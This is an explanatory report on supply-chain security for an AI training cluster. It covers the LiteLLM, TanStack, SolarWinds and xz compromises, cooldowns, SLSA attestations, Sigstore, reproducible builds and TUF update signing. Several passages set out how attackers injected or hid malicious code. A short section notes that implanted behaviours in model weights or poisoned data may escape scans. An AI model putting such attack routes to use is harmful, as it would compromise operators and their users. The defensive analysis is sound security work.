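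*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

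### Listing components and mirroring them

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software. An operator who keeps one for every container image can check within minutes whether a newly discovered bad release is on the cluster. Many people who installed LiteLLM in March had not chosen it, because frameworks for building AI agents and similar tools could install it as an indirect dependency.

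LiteLLM needed the same kind of information in May 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its users they were safe because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that library. An SBOM cannot stop an attack, but it takes little effort to produce if the build system generates it, though automatic tools often miss C and C++ libraries compiled into a larger package.

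An internal mirror is a server that holds the operator's own copies of approved packages. The build machines download from it and have no connection to public registries, so a new release cannot enter a build until someone adds it to the mirror. The operator pays for storage and for staff to handle requests. Staff also have to delete bad releases from the mirror, since a quarantine on PyPI does not affect copies stored elsewhere.

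An attack on PyTorch in December 2022 shows why the mirror has to be the only source of packages. PyTorch's test versions relied on a package called torchtriton, which the project distributed from its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The installation tool, pip, checked both places and installed the one from PyPI. For about five days, people who used pip to install the Linux test version received the attacker's package, which collected files and system information. A mirror that searches the public registry for any package name it does not hold would allow a similar attack.

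### Fixing versions by hash

Developers use a lock file to record the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. The build then installs only those versions, even when newer ones exist, and rejects any file whose hash does not match. PyPI warns that a common shortcut, the "pip freeze" command, records versions without hashes.

The hashes matter because an attacker can sometimes change what an existing version label refers to. Schneider notes in *Dependency cooldowns* that TeamPCP overwrote many existing versions in the Trivy compromise. A build that specified one of those versions by name would have received the attackers' code. Specifying an exact hash would have prevented this.

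Software pinned to one version accumulates known flaws as it ages. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined packages in the Java registry Maven and found that the median delay between a fix's release and its adoption was 110.6 days without Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. That is longer than the invented cluster's 90-day run.

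A matching hash did not protect anyone who downloaded the bad releases, because PyPI calculated the hash from the file that the attackers uploaded. If an engineer had recorded the hash of version 1.82.6 before 24 March, every later build would have installed that clean file. But if the engineer had asked for the newest version that morning, PyPI would have supplied version 1.82.8 with a matching hash. If the build then wrote this hash into a new lock file, every server installing from it would have received the same malware and passed the check.

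Checking signatures would not have caught the October attack either, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. Comparing the package with the project's real source code would have revealed the malicious code both times. In March the repository did not contain that code, and in October it came from a lookalike repository. LiteLLM made this comparison after the March attack to confirm that 20 earlier PyPI releases were clean.

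### Blocking code that runs during installation

Some packages run scripts while a package manager installs them, so malicious code can run before anyone uses the package. In Python, an operator can prevent this by accepting only wheels, which are prebuilt packages that pip unpacks without running their code. Some packages exist only as source code, including GPU libraries that have to match the local driver and compiler. The operator has to build these on a separate machine without credentials and add the results to the mirror.

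This step would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware. Version 1.82.8 was a wheel, and its code ran the next time Python started, which could be seconds later on a busy build machine. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the October malware as using the same kind of start-up hook.

### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period is a rule against installing a new release until it has been public for a set time. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had already adopted it. Dependabot and several package managers added waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 to keep out malicious releases.

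William Woodruff made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that he recommended waiting seven days and expected an 80–90% reduction in exposure. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that Dependabot now waits at least three days before proposing an update, unless it fixes a security flaw. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports a proposal by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation that every tool should support one setting for the whole machine. Without it, a developer has to configure each tool separately and may forget one.

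The table applies both periods to the releases described above and to two invented ones.

| Malicious release | Time available | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Telnyx, March | 3 h 42 min | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| LiteLLM, October, on PyPI | 1 h 43 min | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| LiteLLM, October, container images | 2 h 34 min | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
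| Invented: found after five days | 5 days | Lets it in | Keeps it out |
| Invented: found after 30 days | 30 days | Lets it in | Lets it in |

A three-day wait before installing a new release would have worked as well as a seven-day wait in every real case here. The four extra days help only when someone discovers a malicious release between the third day and the seventh. Neither wait would have kept out the backdoor in the compression library xz, which stayed hidden for about five weeks in 2024. Neither wait helps when an attacker overwrites an old version, as with Trivy, if the tool enforcing the wait still counts from the original release date.

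Waiting therefore mainly protects against criminals who steal credentials from as many people as possible, because such attacks tend to be discovered quickly. A state that wanted to degrade one company's training run could publish a change that did nothing on other machines, and probably nobody would notice it within seven days.

### Urgent fixes

The main drawback of waiting is that fixes arrive late. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* describes attackers using a flaw in LiteLLM a day and a half after it became public in spring 2026. If the fix came out at the same time as the disclosure, an operator with a strict seven-day waiting rule would have stayed vulnerable for another five and a half days. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours.

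AI models can compare two versions of a program and work out which flaw the newer one fixes, so LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when it releases a fix, even if it has not yet announced the flaw. From 6 October it tried giving enterprise customers a critical fix through a private registry, three weeks before the public release. LiteLLM judged the trial a success, but engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice, and the company found it so hard to reach all its customers that the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned.

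The trial overlapped with a push to add fixes to older versions. LiteLLM relaxed the approval rule that the October attacker exploited because of that push, so the extra work from one security measure may have helped to weaken the approval rule.

An operator needs a way to install urgent fixes without waiting. Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period by default for security updates, but only when a release has been identified as one. In the Maven study, 271 of 332 unannounced fixes came out before the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, so an automatic exception would have missed them at first. However, if a flaw became public more than seven days after its fix, the waiting period would already have ended when the fix became urgent.

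A training cluster should need fewer exceptions to the wait than a public website. The LiteLLM flaw endangered services that outsiders could reach over a network, and they can't reach most software on a cluster. A reasonable rule is that a named engineer may skip the wait after confirming that attackers could reach the flaw and that an independent source has described it. The package's release notes don't count as an independent source, because an attacker who controls the package also writes the notes. The update should still go through scanning and testing.

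### Who finds bad releases if everyone waits

Waiting to install a new release protects people only if somebody discovers the malware in the meantime. Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait depend on others to install new releases first and suffer any harm. If everyone waited seven days, the malware might just reach its first victims on the eighth day.

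The March compromise supports this objection, since the malware was discovered when it crashed the machines of people who had installed it. Other discoveries depend less on victims. Machluf, who works for a security company, reported the October release 27 minutes after it appeared. PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan new packages, and reports from a trusted group of them triggered the automatic quarantine of Telnyx. These researchers have no reason to wait, but they may still miss malware that acts only in certain environments, such as a large training job.

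An operator can free-ride less by testing new releases on isolated machines during the waiting period and reporting anything suspicious. The wait then adds little delay, because the operator would have to run the tests anyway.

### Scanning, testing and promoting

Scanners look for known vulnerabilities and known malware, and some compare a new version with the previous one. Comparing file names would have flagged version 1.82.8, which added a start-up file that a library of this kind rarely needs. The main drawback of scanning is the time engineers spend on false alarms. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends an automatic filter that holds back suspicious releases before they reach a company's developers. Sonatype sells such a filter. Waiting does not stop malware that outlasts the waiting period, as Sonatype rightly points out, but a filter that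 failed to recognise the malware would also let it through.

The scanner is also outside software, so an operator should put it through the same intake procedure as everything else and run it without access to secrets or an open internet connection. LiteLLM would probably have avoided the March compromise if it had pinned its scanner, Trivy, to a hash or run it where it could not read the publishing credentials.

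The next step is to run the software on machines that hold no real credentials and cannot reach the internet, while recording every connection it attempts. The March malware tried to contact an unfamiliar server as soon as it collected its data, so even a short test could have exposed it. Engineers can also run a brief training job on fixed data and compare the results with those from the previous image, which may reveal a change in the arithmetic. For the invented cluster, a one-day test on eight servers (64 accelerators) would cost about $3,100 at $2 per accelerator-hour.

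Malware can stay inactive during a test, much as fast16's carrier normally avoided machines with certain security products. Testing is more likely to catch malware from careless criminals than from a state that has studied the operator's methods.

Promotion means copying the approved image to the registry from which the scheduler starts jobs. The operator should copy the exact image that passed the tests, because a fresh build could contain something different. The scheduler should request the image by its hash rather than by a label. On 21 October, LiteLLM's "latest" and "main-stable" labels pointed to the malicious image, so a system that requested either label would have received it. Having a second person approve the promotion takes a few minutes and gives the operator a record of who let the software in.

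### Model files

Developers often download models as well as code, for example to filter training data or grade answers. Some model files can run code when a program opens them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which PyTorch has long used for checkpoints. An attacker who replaced such a checkpoint could run code on the cluster when training resumed.

The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. By default, PyTorch has also blocked arbitrary code in the files it loads since version 2.6, released in January 2025, although users can turn that protection off. An operator can accept only safetensors files from outside and convert anything else on an isolated machine. Some models also come with their own Python code, which needs the same checks as any other package.

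A model stored in a safe format may still have an implanted behaviour in its weights, which neither a malware scanner nor a hash can detect. The operator can record where each model came from and limit what it may influence. A downloaded model that grades every answer in a training run can shape the new model far more than one that only removes duplicate documents, so it deserves much closer testing.

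## Building software so that it can be traced to reviewed source code

An intake procedure controls which files reach the cluster, but a file can pass every check and still differ from the reviewed source code. An attacker who interferes with the build may leave nothing in the source for a reviewer to find. This can affect both the packages that a cluster operator downloads from others and the container images it builds with them.

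### SolarWinds and xz

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. In 2019 hackers broke into the company, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a small program on the server that built Orion. When a build began, this program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the infected update with its genuine key. As many as 18,000 customers installed infected updates from March 2020 onwards. Nobody publicly reported the attack until December, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to Orion.

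The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software was not in the company's source repository, and the compromised release had a valid signature, so neither reviewing the source code nor checking the signature would have revealed it. Building Orion again on an unconnected machine and comparing the result with the release could have revealed the tampering. SolarWinds later began to build its releases in several separate environments and compare the results.

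In the xz attack of 2024, the attacker was the person who made the releases. Most Linux systems include xz, a compression library. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. The public repository contained malicious code disguised as test files, but Jia Tan put the build script that activated it only in the release archives that Linux distributors downloaded. On some systems, the resulting library would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz.

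Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the extra script, and building xz directly from the repository would have produced a harmless library. But Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository, though someone would have been more likely to read it there, so tracing a package to its source is useful only if someone trustworthy has reviewed that source.

### What a build attestation contains

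A build attestation is a signed statement of a package's provenance (its source and build steps). A common format comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public standard that grades how well a build resists tampering. The table shows the main parts of an SLSA attestation for a training image on the invented cluster.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The training image whose hash begins 9f3c |
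| Build type | The company's standard procedure for container images |
| External parameters | Repository "trainer", branch "release" |
| Resolved dependencies | Source version 7b1e, NVIDIA's base image and 412 Python packages, each with its hash |
| Builder | The company's isolated build service |
| Run details | Build 20417, from 14:02 to 14:31 UTC |
| By-products | The hash of the build log |
| Signature | Made with the build service's key |

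The build service declares that it made this exact image by applying the standard procedure to version 7b1e of the "trainer" source code.

External parameters are the choices that a person or program makes when starting a build. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so whoever receives the package has to check them. Without this check, an attacker who can start a build but can't change the source might choose a different repository or a dangerous setting.

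The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because even SLSA's highest build level requires only that the builder make a best effort to record them. If a build script downloads another file while it runs, the attestation may not include it. An operator can reduce this problem by blocking the build machines' network access to everything except the internal mirror, whose logs show what each build downloaded.

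### Connecting the steps with in-toto

Software goes through several steps besides the build, such as review, testing and promotion, and an attacker could swap the files between two of them. In-toto, a framework that academic researchers published in 2019, lets a project detect such a swap. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one and how the files should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files.

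On the hypothetical cluster, the build service would sign a record of the hash of the image it made, and the test system would do the same for the image it tested. If someone replaced the image between the two steps, the two hashes would not match. A verifier with the owner's plan could also detect if the test's signed record was missing.

SLSA uses in-toto's format for its attestations. In a 2023 post on the SLSA blog, Aditya Sirish and Tom Hennen wrote that many people therefore think in-toto is only a format and overlook its rules for verifying a whole chain of steps. An operator who adopts the format without those rules will have signed records but no automatic way to tell when one is missing.

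### How Sigstore ties a signature to an identity

A signature is reliable only if its secret key is secure, and someone who steals a long-lived key can use it for months. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, avoids this by using a new key for each signature.

The build platform first gives a job a short-lived identity token that records the job's repository and the set of instructions it is running. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. If the token is genuine, Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the job's identity for about ten minutes. The job signs the attestation, enters the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the private key.

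Anyone can later check that the signature is valid, that the job made it while the certificate was in force and that the certificate names the expected project. Entries in the Rekor log are linked by hashes, so its operators can't alter or remove one without leaving an inconsistency that others can detect. A project can also find signatures in its name that it did not make, but only if someone checks the log for them.

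A company that does not want to publish the names of its internal repositories can run a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders then cannot monitor the log. With either the public or a private copy, anyone who steals a job's identity token while the job is running can sign as that job.

### What the operator has to check

An attestation provides protection only if someone checks it against what they expected. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification describes the main checks, which the hypothetical cluster's scheduler could make before it starts an image.

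The scheduler verifies the signature and checks that the signer is allowed to sign for the builder named in the attestation. GitHub, for example, is allowed to sign for its own build service but not for Google's. The scheduler also checks that the hash in the attestation matches the image. It then looks up the builder's trust level in a list kept by the operator, because a builder can claim a higher level than it has earned. Finally, it checks that the source repository, build type and external parameters match what the operator expects, and it should reject the image if any parameter is unfamiliar.

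A policy that checks only for a valid attestation is nearly useless. An attacker can copy a project's code, add a backdoor and build the copy on a reputable platform, which will issue a valid attestation that accurately names the copy as the source.

Checking the repository named in an attestation can also fail against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, which used a lookalike repository. GitHub's standard attestations name the repository that contains the build instructions, so they may still name the right one even if those instructions fetch code from somewhere else.

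An operator can write exact expectations for the provenance of its own images. For outside packages, it can accept the provenance of the first version it uses and investigate if a later version's provenance lists a different repository or builder. This will cause false alarms whenever a project moves, and some packages have no provenance to compare. According to SLSA, a policy covering indirect dependencies will almost always need exceptions. SLSA also allows a trusted verifier to check many attestations and sign a single summary, so a group of AI developers could share the work.

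### SLSA's build and source levels

SLSA grades builds and source code on separate tracks. The *Build* overview defines three build levels above zero, and the *Source* requirements define four source levels. A package can have a high build level and a low source level, or the reverse.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was made, possibly unsigned | Version control |
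| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | A permanent history, with evidence of who made each change |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Continuous enforcement of the project's rules on protected branches |
| 4 | None | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

At SLSA level 1, build records are easy to forge. Level 2 prevents changes to the package after the build and deters employees who fear losing their jobs, but someone who controls the build steps may still be able to corrupt the build. Level 3 is meant to stop that person too. SLSA recommends level 3 for most software releases, although it usually requires major changes to the build platform.

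Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider who runs the build platform, or an attacker who has taken it over, as happened at SolarWinds. The SLSA project reasonably suggests only that its higher levels would have made that attack harder. It is drafting a separate track for detecting tampering with the build environment.

SLSA dropped its early source requirements from version 1.0 in 2023 to concentrate on builds, then restored them in a more complete form as the source track in version 1.2. SLSA (2025) put the second release candidate of that version out for public comment. These requirements would have been relevant to LiteLLM, where the October attacker switched off the protection on the release pipeline. At source level 3, that lapse would interrupt the record of continuous enforcement, and a user who required the level could refuse the release. This works only if the service that hosts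 the code issues evidence of that enforcement, and SLSA leaves the detailed format to each service.

Source level 4 doesn't fit AI agents well. The standard defines a trusted person as a human, so a change written by an agent needs approval from two people. An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as GitHub's Dependabot, if nobody acting alone can influence its identity or code. But a language model can also be influenced by text it reads while working, even if nobody changes its code. A company whose agents write most of its software could exempt them and still claim level 4, but the claim would then apply to only a small part of the code.

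Level 4 might not have stopped the xz attack either. It would have required a second maintainer to approve the malicious test files, but these looked like the compressed data that a compression library needs for testing. Requiring a second approval is more useful for training code, because people can read most of it.

### TanStack: valid attestations for malicious packages

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on the npm registry, all with valid attestations. The malware stole cloud credentials and used its victims' access to infect other projects, including a Mistral library.

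According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, the attack began the previous day, when the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to a TanStack repository. One of the project's automated checks ran outsiders' code with the project's permissions. The attacker's code used those permissions to plant malicious files in a cache, a store of packages that builds reuse to save time.

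When maintainers merged unrelated changes the next day, the release job loaded the infected cache. The malicious code ran during testing, took the job's identity token from memory and published the packages directly, so the attacker did not need a stolen npm password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) puts all the uploads between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC and confirms that the attacker did not modify the release instructions.

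Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that it could have lasted much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the tests. A waiting period before installing new releases would have kept the malicious packages out, regardless of their attestations.

OpenAI disclosed that the malware also affected two of its employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from some internal code repositories, as Sharma reports in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had compromised customer data, its intellectual property or its published software. The people who write a training cluster's code may well have a website library on their laptops, even if the cluster never runs one.

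Several reports described the TanStack attestations as SLSA build level 3. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were genuine but that npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2. Level 3 forbids a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build. The attack depended on all three, so a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this route.

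That reading of the standard is accurate, and the rule about caches is explicit, but the reading was less useful to TanStack's users. If they had required level 3, they would have rejected the malicious packages along with every genuine TanStack release from the same builder. Only TanStack could have moved its builds to a safer platform. GitHub's route to level 3 requires projects to use a shared set of build instructions instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

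Level 2 would still help against an attack like the one on PyTorch in 2022. A user who required provenance from PyTorch's repository would have rejected the fake torchtriton package, because the attacker could not have produced that provenance.

Checking the contents of the TanStack attestations could not have distinguished the malicious packages from the genuine ones, since the repository, the instructions and the builder were all correct. But the malicious packages appeared during two release jobs that both ended in failure, so an alert for packages published during failed jobs would have caught them. SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. Researchers noticed the packages within 20 minutes, so most of that saving would have to come from removing them faster.

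A SLSA level doesn't show that the source code is safe, that its author is honest or that its dependencies meet the same standard. It also doesn't show whether a project has given its automated jobs more permission than they need, which is how the TanStack attack began.

Similar attacks continued after May. Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, described changes that GitHub had made to npm and GitHub Actions by July. Socket (2026), in *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, reported that attackers published ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another such package in September.

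These packages came through trusted publishing, a system in which a registry accepts releases from a named build job instead of requiring a password. This removes passwords that criminals could steal and reuse, but it makes the build job a more valuable target. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described a weakness in how the system handled names.

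### Rebuilding software to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file. Independent parties can then repeat a supplier's build on their own machines and compare hashes. If the supplier's build system has added a backdoor, the hashes will differ.

Many programs don't build identically by default, because the output may include the build time, a folder name or a list of files in arbitrary order. Developers can remove most of these differences. The Linux distribution Debian has made well over 90% of its packages reproducible in its own tests.

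Rebuilding Orion from source would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor if the builds had been reproducible. Rebuilding would also have exposed the TanStack malware, because a rebuilder would not have shared the infected cache. A company that downloaded its TanStack packages from the rebuilder would have avoided the malware even without comparing hashes. However, a rebuilder who started from the xz release archive would have reproduced its backdoor exactly, so the rebuild has to start from the reviewed source.

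An operator could rebuild much of its own software. If each package took ten minutes, rebuilding the 11,508 that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would take about 80 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 100. Paying engineers to investigate builds that fail or don't match would cost more. Sensible packages to start with would be those that run with the most permissions, such as container software, and those that do the arithmetic.

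Extra rebuilders reduce the risk only if their weaknesses are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting any one builder. The chance of corrupting all three of a set of independent builders is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if all three use the same compiler, a 1% chance that someone has tampered with it means at least a 1% chance that all three produce the same corrupted file, which is 80 times higher.

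### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could contain a backdoor that did not appear in any source code.

Thompson described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice the code that did this, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source and insert both pieces of malicious code whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the source, and compiling the clean source with the existing compiler would still produce an infected compiler.

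Reproducible builds do not reveal an infected compiler if everyone uses it, because everyone gets the same infected file and all the hashes match. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't make a program trustworthy if the tools that process it are untrustworthy.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The test needs a second compiler of unrelated origin. Here, *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source code, *T* is the unrelated compiler, and *A*(*s*) is the program *A* produces when it compiles *s*.

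The tester first confirms that the suspect compiler, *A*, can reproduce itself from its source code, *s*, which means that *A*(*s*) is identical to *A*. The tester then compiles *s* with the unrelated compiler, *T*, to make *X* = *T*(*s*). *X* and *A* will contain different machine instructions because two compilers translate the same code differently. But if *T* translates *s* faithfully, *X* will behave as the source code describes.

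In the last step, the tester uses *X* to compile the source again. If *A* has not been tampered with, *X* and *A* both do what the same source code specifies, so they should produce identical output from the same input, and *X*(*s*) should equal *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's tricks, *X*(*s*) will lack them, so the two files will differ.

The second compiler, *T*, can contain backdoors, as long as none would affect this compilation in the same way as a backdoor in the compiler being tested. An attacker would therefore have to anticipate which second compiler the tester might choose and corrupt that one too. Wheeler applied the test to the widely used GCC compiler, with Intel's compiler as *T*, and also showed that the test detected a Lisp compiler containing a deliberate attack.

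The test proves only that the compiler matches its source, so people still have to review the source. It also requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, and a mismatch may have an innocent cause. Another approach is to rely on as little existing software as possible. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, showed how to build its software starting from a 357-byte program, although they still had to trust the machine and the operating system that ran the build.

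A compiler backdoor is an unlikely threat to the invented cluster, since many easier attacks would work. An operator aiming for SL3 can reasonably leave testing for such backdoors to the maintainers of its Linux distribution.

### Why GPU software is harder to trace

The usual checks are difficult to apply to the software closest to the accelerator. NVIDIA publishes source code for the part of its driver that runs in the Linux kernel, but not for the larger part that programs call or for the firmware on the chip. It releases cuBLAS, its main library for matrix arithmetic, only as machine code. Outsiders can't rebuild these components without the source, so the operator has to rely on NVIDIA's signature and on whatever NVIDIA reveals about its build system.

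Developers write many of the calculations for a GPU as small programs called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel). An open-source compiler can handle the first stage of translating a kernel, but a closed NVIDIA program normally handles the last stage, which produces the chip's instructions. No independent replacement for that program is ready for a large training run, so operators cannot use Wheeler's method of compiling with an unrelated tool where it would be most useful. AMD publishes the source of most of its GPU compiler and libraries, so an operator could check more of AMD's software this way, though not the chip's firmware.

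Some GPU kernels are not generated until training starts. The driver can finish translating a kernel on the server, and PyTorch can generate several versions, time them and keep the fastest. Two identical servers may therefore run different kernels from the same container image. These kernels have no attestation of their own, although the image's attestation covers the program that generates them. An operator can reduce this gap by generating the kernels during the build, including them in the image and turning off generation on the cluster, but engineers then have to build a new image whenever they change the shape of the model.

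The operator can still test what the closed software does. Engineers can run the same matrix calculation on a GPU and on an ordinary processor whose software comes from another supplier, then check that the answers agree within the expected rounding error. This could catch a crude change to the arithmetic, such as the rescaling that fast16 performed, but a kernel that gave wrong results only on certain inputs would probably pass.

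### Extending attestations to data, training and models

An attested container image shows which program the cluster was supposed to run, but not which data the program read or which checkpoint it started from. Two works from 2026 discuss how far attestations could also cover the data and the checkpoint, and they differ in how optimistic they are.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims about a training run's data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs, bound to the hash of the resulting model. Before a model or dataset enters a trusted environment, an automatic gate would check its claims and allow it, block it or quarantine it for a person to examine. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signer's identity and uses a file format that can run code. The gate quarantines it until someone converts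 the file or supplies better evidence.

This is a practical way to organise checks that already exist, but Tan and colleagues have not yet tested it. They plan to test it on an imitation of the 2022 PyTorch attack, malicious models from the Hugging Face platform and models with implanted behaviours. Their main measure would be the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files will matter just as much. They acknowledge that inspecting a model's files can't reliably reveal an implanted behaviour.

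Cesarano and Monperrus are more sceptical, arguing that with attestations, people have to trust whoever signs for the model instead of the model itself. If an attacker controls the training cluster, the cluster will issue valid provenance for a poisoned run. An independent party can't disprove that provenance by repeating the run, because results also differ between runs that nobody has tampered with.

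Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the steps that can be repeated exactly from those that cannot. Preparing a dataset or converting a finished model to another format should give the same result every time, so another team can repeat the work and compare hashes. Then only the training itself depends on trusting the cluster. This is the most useful proposal for an operator today because it needs no new technology. They also discuss checking whether a repeated run is statistically similar to the original, and having the hardware sign a record of the process, but they note that neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

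SLSA's format allows any number of inputs, so an attestation for a model made by merging two others could list both parent models and a dataset. Their objection that SLSA and in-toto can represent only products with a single parent therefore seems too strong. The format does lack a standard place for other facts that matter in AI, such as the test score a model had to reach before release. A more serious problem is that the list of inputs may be incomplete, since someone who secretly added poisoned data would have a strong reason to leave it out.

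For the invented cluster, each attestation would most naturally cover the training between two checkpoints. It would record the starting checkpoint, the container image, the data, the settings and the hash of the resulting checkpoint. A return to an earlier checkpoint or a planned change, such as the new data mixture that the K2 Team introduced partway through its largest run, would appear as a change of inputs with its own approval.

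Hashing checkpoints would cost little. If a checkpoint occupies 10 terabytes across the cluster's 2,000 servers, each server has to hash 5 gigabytes, which takes about five seconds at one gigabyte per second. Even if training stopped for those five seconds, the idle time would cost about $44. Pausing to hash a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would cost about $96,000, or 0.14% of the price of the run.

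The chain of attestations would expose an employee who restarted the run from an altered checkpoint or an unapproved image, provided that the employee did not control the signing system. It would not expose an employee who persuaded a colleague to approve a harmful change, or show that a dataset was already poisoned when the operator first recorded its hash.

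## Signing updates and installing them on the cluster

The operator has to deliver each finished image from the build system to the 2,000 servers of the invented cluster, along with updates to their drivers, system packages and monitoring tools. An attacker who controls the delivery route can send a server an old release with a known flaw, or hide a new release that fixes one, without forging a signature, because the old release's signature is still valid. The operator therefore has to tell every server which signed software is current, stop unapproved software from running and limit how fast a bad update can spread.

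### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public design for update systems that stay safe even if an attacker controls the download server or steals some of the signing keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF splits signing authority among four roles, each of which signs its own small file.

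| Role | Contents of its signed file | Recommended place for its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys each role may use, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of every file that servers may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online, because a program signs it frequently |

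When a server checks for a new driver, it starts with a trusted copy of the root file, which administrators installed when they set the server up. It downloads any newer root files one version at a time, then downloads the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot file. The snapshot file identifies the current targets file, and the targets file gives the driver's hash. At every stage the server checks that enough of the right keys have signed, that the version number has not gone down and that the file has not expired. The installer receives the driver only if its hash matches.

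In a rollback attack, an attacker offers the server an old driver that has a valid signature but a well-known flaw. To prevent this, the server stores the version number of the last signed list of drivers it accepted and rejects any older list. Administrators can still return to an earlier driver by signing a new list that includes it.

In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending the server outdated files so that it never receives an urgent fix. The timestamp file limits this by expiring quickly. If it lasts one day, an attacker can hide an update for at most a day before the server reports a problem. However, if the operator's own signing service fails for more than a day, that would also block updates, although a training job already running would continue.

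A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never current at the same time. For example, one team might sign the list of drivers and another the list of mathematical libraries. An attacker could pair Monday's drivers with Friday's libraries, a combination that nobody had tested and that might give slightly different results. The snapshot file names one version of each list, so the server would reject the pair.

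TUF does not examine what the files do, so it would have delivered the infected SolarWinds update, which SolarWinds itself had approved. TUF can also distribute the keys that other checks depend on. Petrov (2026) describes a private copy of Sigstore in which every environment needed an up-to-date list of trusted keys. Copying the list by hand was inconvenient, especially since the keys would change, so TUF distributed it instead.

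### Three keys out of five

A threshold is the number of keys needed to sign a file before a server accepts it. Suppose the operator gives five employees one root key each and requires signatures from any three of them. The table compares this threshold with others, assuming that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable on the day of an emergency.

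| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

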